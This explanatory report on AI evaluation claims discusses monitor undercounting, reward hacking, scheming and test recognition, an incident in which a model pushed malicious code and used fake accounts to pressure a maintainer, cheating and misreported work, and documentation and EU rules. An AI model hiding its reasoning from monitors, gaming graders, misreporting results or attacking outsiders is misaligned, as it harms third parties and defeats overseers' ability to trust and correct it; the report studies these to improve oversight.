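Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test runs. It recognises 10 percent of them as tests and behaves well in those. In the other 900 it misbehaves 20 percent of the time, which makes 180 cases. A monitor notices 90 percent of these, so the developer counts 162. For the next version the developer counts 81. Any of these changes would produce that number:

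- The model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs it doesn't recognise, instead of 20 (900 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 81).
- The monitor notices 45 percent of the cases, instead of 90 (180 × 0.45 = 81).
- The model recognises 55 percent of the runs as tests, instead of 10 (450 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 81).

In each case, the developer could truthfully announce that observed misbehavior had fallen by half. But a deployer would get a better-behaved model only in the first case, unless the model also mistook ordinary use for a test.

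### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google described an example of the second explanation when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, a form of specification gaming, to a model's written reasoning during a small training run. No production model came out of that run.

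Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to gaming became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The last two figures are therefore shares of the shortcuts, not of all the model's solutions. The 61 percent is a fall in wording, but it is easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed, which would change the conclusion. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them, a 61 percent fall in the number mentioned would leave 35. These would be 63.6 percent of a new total of about 54, so the model would be taking roughly half as many shortcuts as before.

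But Google also looked at the solutions and found that features associated with shortcuts had become 26 percent more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, there were 126 for every 100 before.

| What fell by 61 percent | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after | Mentioned | Unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of mentioned shortcuts (a misreading) | 100 | 54 | 89 → 35 | 11 → 20 |
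| Words related to gaming (what Google measured) | 100 | 126 | 89 → 80 | 11 → 46 |

The second row is an estimate, because the features of a solution are only a proxy for whether the model took a shortcut. If the estimate is right, the model mentioned only about 10 percent fewer shortcuts while using 61 percent fewer of the related words. Perhaps it described its remaining shortcuts more briefly, or wrote less about shortcuts it considered but didn't take. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the problem grew by about a quarter.

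In a similar Google run without visible reasoning, the model's remarks about gaming stayed roughly constant. So the penalty probably caused the drop, rather than training in general, although two runs are not much evidence about how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Training a model against a lie detector can likewise teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending partly on how accurate the detector is.

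Monitors can also miss behavior without such an accident, because some models have more control than others over what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for measuring such control didn't exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A monitor that worked well on last year's model may therefore raise fewer alarms on this year's because it misses more.

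### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and the research organisation Apollo Research tried to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. As a proxy for scheming, they counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught the models a short set of principles, such as taking no covert actions and reporting any violations, and had them reason about the principles before acting.

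Other researchers built the tests separately, using different methods, so that the models couldn't do well just by repeating what they had practised. Across more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, but some serious failures remained.

On conversations resembling ordinary use of ChatGPT, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. A typical deception was claiming to have improved a user's code without doing so. OpenAI cautions that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because they were measured with different methods, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller. One possible reason is that the models recognised the tests.

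After the anti-scheming training, the models reasoned more often about being in a test. Ordinary training to make models more capable had the same effect. To find out whether this reasoning affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited it. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test and less common when they added such remarks.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the remarks themselves, but it is still imperfect. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove whatever led the model to write it. An inserted remark might also remind the model to behave well. OpenAI doesn't quantify the effect in its announcement, and concludes only that recognition may account for part of the low rates.

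For test recognition alone to explain the fall in o3's rate of covert action from 13 to 0.4 percent, o3 would have to recognise about 97 percent of the tests after training (1 − 0.4/13). This rough calculation assumes that training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and that o3 never acted covertly in tests it recognised. If it sometimes did, the share would have to be higher. So if o3 actually recognised, say, 60 percent of the tests, something else must also have changed. An overseer can use this calculation whenever a developer reports both a fall in misbehavior and a rate of recognition.

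The calculation treats recognition as all or nothing, although a model can be mildly suspicious. It also can't be used to distinguish a model that stopped acting covertly from one that got better at it. OpenAI acknowledges that the two would look the same from the outside, and compares the second to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so he appears as law-abiding as an honest trader but more effective.

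### Replaying a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could test whether newer models behave better because one of its own tests had gone wrong. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, but the model had access to the real internet. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

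Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack with several models. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 varied indications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Each model then continued from there, while another AI system simulated the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

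Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. The even newer Opus 5.5 did not attack. But it wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement.

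The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. In each, the model had a hacking task with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers tested whether it would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
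| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros in the table probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, such as trouble setting up an account, so it might attack where attacking is easier. OpenAI's next two models attacked more often. Opus 5.5's zero comes from 300 runs. By the rule of three, its true rate in such scenarios could be as high as 1 percent, or somewhat higher because each scenario appeared three times.

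### Whether the newer Claude models improved

Three things suggest that these results show an improvement. The newer Claude models wrote that they held back because the attack was out of bounds or would hurt someone, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited obstacles. The researchers also counted what the models did, not just what they wrote about it, so the models are unlikely to have just misbehaved less visibly. Finally, the drop from 60 percent to Opus 5's 1 percent is so large that, by the same calculation as for o3, recognition alone would explain it only if Opus 5 recognised more than 98 percent of the scenarios as tests.

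The main argument against this is that the newer Claude models recognised the tests much more often. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap suggests that a model may notice a test without saying so. Recognition also seems to depend on the test, since Anthropic's own assessment had found Mythos 5 somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in one.

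The models' stated reasons are also weak evidence, because they come from the systems under investigation. Opus 5's result varied greatly by setting. It almost never delivered an attack in the new scenarios, but it often continued one in the replays, where the attack was already under way. A deployer whose agents take over unfinished work should give more weight to the replays.

AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit the fall in misbehavior to better alignment, but they don't say that the model's recognition of the test caused it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates their position by describing Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. On AISI's evidence, Opus 5.5 is probably less inclined than Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, but nobody can yet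 say how much less in situations it believes are real.

A different kind of suspicion can distort a result in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. A model that thinks nobody real is involved may behave worse than it otherwise would, so the 32 percent could be too high, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

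### Telling the model that it is in a test

An easier way to study test recognition is to tell the model about the test and see what changes. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (November 2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt the model to cheat. The researcher added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

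| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but a large difference to the newer one. The newer model cheated about 40 percent less than the older one without the line, and 87 percent less with it. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the improvement between versions. The 40 percent figure is the better guide to ordinary use, but it may still be too high, since Fable 5.2 could sometimes recognise the temptation without help.

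On most of the other trap tasks in the same benchmark, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task whose grading happened to be flawed. Some of the cheating was hard to spot from the model's reports. At first peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged honest runs, because the model's accounts of its solutions sounded fine, but then found that the numbers in those accounts didn't match the code. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so the exact rates matter less than the method, which a deployer could copy in an afternoon with its own tasks.

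### Evidence that separates the explanations

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, recalls a game-playing program that designers had rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, the two strategies look the same, and moving the coin tells them apart. An overseer similarly needs measurements whose results depend on which explanation is true. In the example of the 1,000 runs, these three would be enough:

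| Measurement | The behavior became rarer | It became less visible | The model recognised more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the monitor noticed | 162 → 81 | 162 → 81 | 162 → 81 |
| Cases found by checking the model's actions directly | 180 → 90 | 180 → 180 | 180 → 90 |
| Share of unrecognised runs with misbehavior | 20% → 10% | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% |

For the second row, someone has to compare the model's actions with its account of them, for instance by reading its code, its commands or the bank's records. Google did a version of this when it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. If nobody can establish what happened, as with many lies, the developer can plant known cases of misbehavior in transcripts from the old and new versions and check whether the monitor catches as many in both. The planted cases have to resemble what the new version would do, which is hard to guarantee.

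The third row is the hardest to fill in. Excluding runs in which the model mentions a test helps, but the model may recognize a test without writing that down. Experiments like peralice's and OpenAI's help by changing what the model is told or what its reasoning contains. If misbehavior is equally rare whether or not the model has reason to suspect a test, recognition is a less likely explanation. Tasks copied from real use, with nothing in them that looks like a trap, are better still. After release, a deployer can check a random sample of the model's work.

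The developer should put the old and new versions through the same tests, with the same tools and the same definition of misbehavior, and report how many runs each percentage is based on. A developer who has only the first row can still make an accurate claim, such as "Our monitor flagged half as many cases in the new version as in the old one, and we don't yet know why."

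## Writing documentation that lets a deployer predict failures

A deployer who buys the lie detector next year will not have taken part in any of the six checks. They learn the results from the claim record. The best test of a claim record is whether someone can read it before switching the system on and predict where the system will probably fail.

### What goes into a claim record

| Field | What to write | Failure a reader could foresee |
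|---|---|---|
| Exact reading | The one sense in which the writer means the claim | The deployer needs a different sense |
| Definition and labelling rule | What counted as a positive case, who decided, and from what information | The system and the deployer's staff disagree about which cases count |
| Test population | Where the cases came from, and how many there were of each kind | Worse results on kinds that the test left out |
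| Score, uncertainty and threshold | Hit rate and false-alarm rate at a stated threshold, with intervals | Too many alarms to investigate, or too many misses |
| Training objective and grader | What earned the reward, and what information the grader had | The system satisfies the grader without doing the task |
| Access to grading | Every way the system could read the answers or affect its own score | Passes that the system did not earn |
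| Domain assumptions | What must be true where the deployer uses the system | Failure wherever an assumption is false |
| Known failures | Failures seen so far, including unfavorable test results | The same failures again |
| Version | The exact system, settings and tools | The deployer runs a system that nobody tested |
| End conditions | Changes after which the claim no longer holds | Reliance on an outdated result |

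A deployer can predict specification gaming mainly from the documentation's fields on the training objective and access to grading. Some proxy failures involve no gaming, such as when a detector was never exposed to the deployer's language. For predicting these, the labelling rule, test population, domain assumptions and end conditions matter most. Known failures can help predict both kinds of problem.

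A deployer can predict a failure from one sentence about how the training data was labelled. In a lie-detection experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counted as a lie if the researchers had told the model to deceive and it then gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Every lie in the training data therefore came with an instruction to lie. A bank whose assistant has no such instruction can predict, without seeing a score, that the detector may have learned to recognise the instruction and so may miss the assistant's lies. For this reason, the researchers also tested their detectors on other kinds of lie.

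The exact reading can be just as informative. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes a common type of lie detector as a probe that learns to recognise when a model internally represents its own output as false. If the record included that reading, the bank would not expect an alarm when its assistant leaves out the yearly fee.

The score field needs a hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate as well as an AUROC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.571 to 0.722 for five probes on deception that differed from their training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the probes caught between 1.8 and 7.5 percent of the deceptive cases, while random guessing would catch 1 percent. The probe with an AUROC of 0.679 caught 1.8 percent, slightly less than the one with 0.571. That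 difference could be chance, but a buyer who saw only the AUROCs would have expected the first probe to catch clearly more. For test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples, where a single false alarm would exceed 1 percent, the paper gives "n/a" instead of a hit rate and explains why, which is better than leaving a blank or giving a number the data couldn't support.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* separates the system's identity, such as its name, version and architecture, from the test conditions, such as its tools, settings and query limits. Documentation should record both, because the same model may behave differently with a new tool. The framework also lists the criterion, such as honesty, separately from the metric, so readers can ask whether the metric was a suitable proxy for it.

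When a field has no answer, the writer should enter "unknown" rather than delete the row, because a reader may assume that a missing entry means there was nothing to report. The writer should also distinguish "unknown" from "tested, no failure found".

### A record for the fine-tuned lie detector

Hopkins and colleagues never claimed that their fine-tuned detector could detect deception, and they put its failure to generalise in their title. But they released their data. A vendor who built the same detector could report its best AUROC, 0.95, and advertise that "the model can detect deception". This is what the record would contain:

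| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact reading | Given a finished conversation, the detector scores how likely it is that the AI model lied |
| Definition and labelling rule | A lie is an answer that conflicts with evidence in the conversation or with the recorded facts, or a denial of knowledge or ability that the model clearly has. Honest mistakes don't count. GPT-5 applied the rule, with instructions not to infer intent, and changed about 25 percent of the original labels |
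| Test population | Twelve settings that put models under pressure; half the lie types for training, the other half for testing on unfamiliar lies; equal numbers of lies and honest answers overall. Balance within each type: unknown |
| Score, uncertainty and threshold | AUROC 0.95 on familiar types and 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Intervals, threshold, hit rate and false-alarm rate: unknown |
| Training objective and grader | Answer "A" (lied) or "B" (truthful) so as to match the label; about 5,000 examples for each training set |
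| Access to grading | The detector cannot change the labels. In some prompt formats it reads the instructions that put the model under pressure, and in one setting these include an order to lie. Score without those instructions: unknown |
| Domain assumptions | The deployer's lies resemble the training lies; GPT-5's labels are correct |
| Known failures | Detectors trained on other lies almost always missed feigned inability; detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Strategic deception in actual use: not tested |
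| Version | Gemma 3, adapted by training a small set of added weights. Exact weights file: unknown |
| End conditions | None stated. A deployer should retest after a change to the monitored model, the prompt format or the kind of task |

The bank can make predictions from this that it couldn't make from the advertisement. If its assistant says "I can't look up that payment" when it can, the lie is a case of feigned inability, and the detector will probably miss it unless its training included such lies. The bank still can't work out how many employees it needs, because the false-alarm rate is unknown.

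Results on omissions will probably be erratic because the labelling instructions are inconsistent, which is apparent only when they are read in full. The instructions required GPT-5 not to infer intent, and to call an answer a lie only if it conflicted with the evidence or denied an ability the model had. But they also listed "deliberately" leaving out important information as a kind of lie, along with statements that are true but misleading. Two careful judges could label the assistant's silence about the yearly fee differently, and each could cite the instructions.

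The unknown balance of lies and honest answers within each lie type also matters. When Hopkins and colleagues collected their examples, every model lied more than 76 percent of the time in the settings with feigned inability, but less than about 32 percent of the time in those that tempted it to agree with the user. If a test took half its conversations from a setting with 76 percent lies and half from one with 24 percent, it would be balanced overall, but a detector that recognised only the setting and ignored the answers would still have an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers may well have removed this shortcut by balancing each type separately, but a buyer should ask.

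The "training objective" entry helps correct what the product's name implies. Training rewarded the detector for agreeing with GPT-5's verdicts, so it also learned GPT-5's mistakes.

### What other formats would have revealed

Researchers have proposed several formats for this kind of documentation. Two failures from earlier sections make a reasonable test of them. In the first, a proxy failure, the detector performed worse on unfamiliar lies. In the second, a case of specification gaming, Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer got high speed scores by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code.

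Model cards, introduced in 2019, describe a trained model, its intended uses and its test results. A card for the lie detector would have revealed the drop if the developer had listed results by kind of lie. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) pointed out that a machine-learning task has three basic elements: the data, the model and what the developer optimises. Datasheets already documented the first and model cards the second, so the paper proposed reward reports to document the third.

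The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has spaces for the system's owner, the period the reward is in force, and the reasons for using reinforcement learning instead of, for example, hand-written rules. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), the full report has six sections, including one on performance metrics and failure modes, and designers keep reassessing the system after deployment. A reward report from Sakana would have had to mention the correctness check, which would have pointed readers to the weakness.

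The formats from 2026 focus on whether the evidence supports the claim. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual model, test and score with a more detailed path. For "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", the path names the collection of tests, the 500-problem test within it, that test's advanced section, and accuracy as the metric. The lie detector's two AUROCs would appear under separate headings, so a vendor couldn't easily quote one as the score for the whole test.

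This format has had the largest trial, in which Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and metric, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as the limit on output length. Three organisations had reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 percent on the same mathematics test. The trial shows that the format can expose gaps in published results, but not that readers make better decisions with a card, although people who tried it in interviews were mostly positive. Reuel and colleagues also warn that a developer could present a complete card as proof of a good test, when it only means that every field is filled in.

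The Validity Case, from *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), is useful because it states what should happen after someone reads it. An institution sets out its claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and why they apply to its own setting. An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the meaning is clear but the evidence is too weak, the institution must find more evidence, narrow the use or delay it. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may rely on the claim only for that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its reliance on it and reconsider past decisions.

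Mukundan and colleagues wrote this for AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but it also applies to the lie detector. "The model can detect deception" is too ambiguous to pass. The engineer's rewritten claim about catching 90 percent of strategic deception is clear, but the evidence for it is too weak. The bank might get permission for a limited use, such as choosing which conversations employees read first. Cooney and colleagues note that even a detector that reacts to something merely correlated with lying can help in an audit.

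The evaluation contract in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* is for claims that one deployed system is better than another. Its most useful addition is exposure, the number of opportunities a system had to fail. If a vendor says that customers reported only three missed lies last year, the bank can't conclude much without knowing how many answers the detector read, how many of them were lies, and whether customers could have noticed the missed ones. The contract also covers who had access to the data and who defined the events, because the company with the best records often has an interest in the result.

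Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, propose a protocol that gives no score when there is too little evidence for one, reports each conclusion separately, and renews the basis for comparison when conditions change. Their "claim ledger" pairs each kind of result with an inference that readers must not draw from it. The entry beside "AUROC 0.95 on familiar types" could be "does not mean that the lie detector catches 95 percent of lies".

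| Format | Would it have revealed the drop on unfamiliar lies? | Would it have pointed to Sakana's loophole? |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Yes, if the developer listed results by kind of lie | Probably not |
| Reward report | Partly, by showing that training rewarded agreement with labels | Yes, by identifying the correctness check as the thing to pass |
| Evaluation Card | Yes, as separate scores | Probably not |
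| Validity Case | Yes, when the deployer had to justify applying the results to its own cases | Only if someone looked for other explanations of the speed |
| Evaluation contract | Yes, as a difference between the tested and the claimed conditions | Only if someone doubted that the score measured speed |
| Claim-safe protocol | Yes, by giving no score for kinds of lie without enough evidence | Probably not |

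The 2026 formats therefore cover proxy failure much better than gaming. None of them has a dedicated field for what the developer rewarded. Reuel and colleagues' literature review produced a heading for "contamination, gaming & awareness", but their platform mostly collects what developers already publish. It records contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, only as free text that doesn't count towards completeness. An overseer who adopts one of these formats should add fields for the training objective and the access to grading.

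There is little evidence that any of these approaches prevents failures. The evaluation contract is conceptual, and Mukundan and colleagues say that the Validity Case still needs testing, including whether different assessors would reach consistent findings. Zhu and Chang tested their protocol only in a simulator. The protocol left 17 of 72 combinations of component and operating condition unscored because there was too little evidence, and later rejected one more. The safety test produced no false detections among 20 components, which Zhu and Chang report as a rate of up to 13.9 percent rather than zero. Leaving combinations unscored could also mean that faults affecting rarely used components are never examined.

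### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A list of known failures leaves out those that nobody has thought of, as recent experience with training AI agents shows. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their training environments (the tasks and graders that an AI system practises on) before training began, but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 sets of environments during the run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how its developers had AI agents attack the environments in advance and repaired the flaws they found. They kept auditing during training because a model that is still learning may discover shortcuts that the earlier search missed.

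A record can still help, because many surprising failures belong to familiar types. Among the environments that the Avalon-M1 team fixed, one included the names of hidden tests in its feedback to the agent, another contained the official solution in its git history, and a third had reference solutions on another branch. A developer can write "the agent can read the project's full git history" under "access to grading" without predicting the exact trick an agent will use. A reader who sees that entry next to a reward for passing tests can predict that some agent will eventually copy the answer.

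Writing the entry properly means trying to pass the test without doing the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirms loopholes in SWE-bench Verified by running the exploits, instead of asking an AI judge or a person whether they look plausible. A record could similarly list which shortcuts the developer tried and which ones passed. Failed attempts are also useful to report, provided the writer says how hard the developer tried.

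Domain assumptions help in a similar way. If the record shows that all test conversations with the bank's assistant were in English, whoever later adds Portuguese has a reason to stop and retest, even if nobody foresaw the change. A field marked "unknown" also helps predict failures, because something nobody has investigated is a likely source of surprises.

A better record wouldn't help with some failures. To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know are lies, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Every confirmed lie in a test is therefore one that somebody could detect in at least one setting, and lies that nobody can detect in any setting are never tested. The developer can't list those lies under known failures and can only state in the record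 that this gap exists.

Some failures appear only in use, such as a new strategy in a more capable model or a slow change in what customers ask, and monitoring is the main defence against them. The bank has to prepare for monitoring before deployment, because it can't reconstruct an error rate later if it didn't log how many answers the detector read. Mukundan and colleagues add that someone needs the authority to suspend the system, and that limits on its use should appear in the interface and in staff procedures, because limits stated only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do.

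Monitors also miss things. In MiMo-V2.6's final training run, confirmed gaming stayed below 2 percent of attempts, but that figure covers only what the audits caught. A monitor can also correctly detect changed conditions when nothing is broken. In Zhu and Chang's simulator, a detector of changed conditions raised 29 alarms on 45 batches of data in which nothing was broken. All 29 came from batches in which demand differed from the detector's reference data, and it raised none on the 15 batches that matched. Counting those alarms as false would give a misleading false-alarm rate of 64 percent. Such an alarm should prompt a retest of the claim, and the end conditions in the record should say so.

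### A short summary that stays true

Most people will rely on a summary of the ten fields, so someone who knows the record should write it. Reuel and colleagues' cards have a summary mode with three fixed entries: what the test measures, the main caveat and the intended use. Missing information appears as a plain-language statement, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

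For the lie detector, "95 percent accurate" would be false, because AUROC is not accuracy. "Achieves an AUROC of 0.95" would be true but would hide the more important result. A summary that stays true to the record could read:

"Given one lie and one honest answer, this detector scores the lie higher about 95 percent of the time for kinds of lie in its training data, and 70 to 75 percent of the time for other kinds. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The detector's false-alarm rate is unknown, and its developers did not test it on strategic deception in actual use."

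The main limitation is in the same sentence as the best result, so anyone who quotes the sentence has to quote both. In the driving study, training that played down the system's limits left people overconfident even though it omitted nothing important for safety. The wording also keeps the record's "unknown" for the false-alarm rate. "Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate" would claim more, since someone may have measured it without publishing the result.

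The writer can check a summary by showing it to someone who hasn't seen the record and asking what they expect the system to do. If the reader expects the detector to notice a misleading omission, or to raise few false alarms, the summary needs another sentence to correct that. If there is room for only one line, it could be "Ranks familiar kinds of lie well and new kinds much less well; false-alarm rate unknown."

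## What the law requires, what developers publish and what readers use

As of December 2026, no general law entitles the bank to a claim record for its lie detector. The European Union has detailed rules on AI documentation, but the most useful documents go to regulators, and many of the rules don't apply yet. Recent US measures mostly concern catastrophic risks and company audits. A deployer therefore has to get most of what it needs through its contract with the vendor, and it helps to know which documents the vendor may have to write anyway.

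### EU rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act sets its strictest documentation duties for high-risk systems, which are mainly systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety-related parts of regulated products. Whether these duties apply can depend on what "the model can detect deception" means. The list includes "polygraphs or similar tools" for police and border authorities, so a tool that detects suspects' lies would count as high-risk, but a tool that detects lies told by a bank's AI assistant isn't on the list.

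The deployer of a high-risk system gets instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training and test data. These requirements go beyond a general statement of capabilities and limitations. If the vendor of a police lie detector knew the system was less accurate in Portuguese, the vendor would have to mention that in the instructions. But Article 13 doesn't require the vendor to explain how it labelled lies or what it rewarded in training.

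Those details belong in a separate file, the technical documentation. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes:

- what the system is "designed to optimise for";
- the assumptions behind the main design choices;
- the labelling procedures, where relevant;
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes;
- why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system.

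The last item nearly covers whether the proxy measures the construct. Annex IV doesn't mention gaming by name, but someone with the optimisation target and the test logs could look for it.

These provisions give deployers no right to this file. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, it is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess some products before they go on sale. So the police force would learn how accurate the detector was in tests, but the regulator would have the information needed to judge whether those tests meant much. Smaller companies can use a simplified form of the file.

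The Act also covers measurement more directly in Article 10, which Mukundan and colleagues point out addresses assumptions about what the data measure and represent. They compare this with a US guide, NIST's Playbook for managing AI risks. The Playbook is voluntary, but it covers much of what an overseer needs. It distinguishes several kinds of validity, discusses proxies for attributes such as honesty, and recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was tested.

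The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private company that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never be entitled to the instructions unless the vendor significantly changes the tool's design.

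Enforcement may also be uneven. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points for supervision, which were due in August 2025.

### EU rules for general-purpose models

Separate duties already apply to developers of *general-purpose* models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The duties mainly benefit *downstream providers*, companies that build someone else's model into their own AI system. The lie detector's vendor is a downstream provider if it built the detector on another company's language model. The bank is one too if it built its assistant this way, but not if it bought a finished product.

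Article 53, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires the developer's information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, size, architecture, input formats and licence, and the type and origin of its training and test data. The list doesn't include test results or what the developer rewarded during training. A developer could complete every item without revealing how often the model deceives its users. A downstream provider could still argue that it needs test results for a "good understanding", because the general duty is broader than the list.

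Regulators can get more information, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the developer must give them on request, including what the model is designed to optimise for. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also describe their evaluation criteria, metrics and results. Developers of openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from both sets of documentation unless their models are in this category.

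Most of this information goes into the Model Documentation Form, which the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced. The form marks each item as meant for downstream providers, the EU's AI Office or national authorities. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission (2025) published the final transparency chapter in July. It covers Annex XII but only the first part of Annex XI, which leaves out the evaluation results in the second part. A completed form therefore isn't evidence that a model performed well in tests.

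The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Downstream providers that consider a developer's technical documentation inadequate can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, according to 高. Such a complaint is probably the detector vendor's most practical legal remedy today.

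The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

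### California and the White House accord

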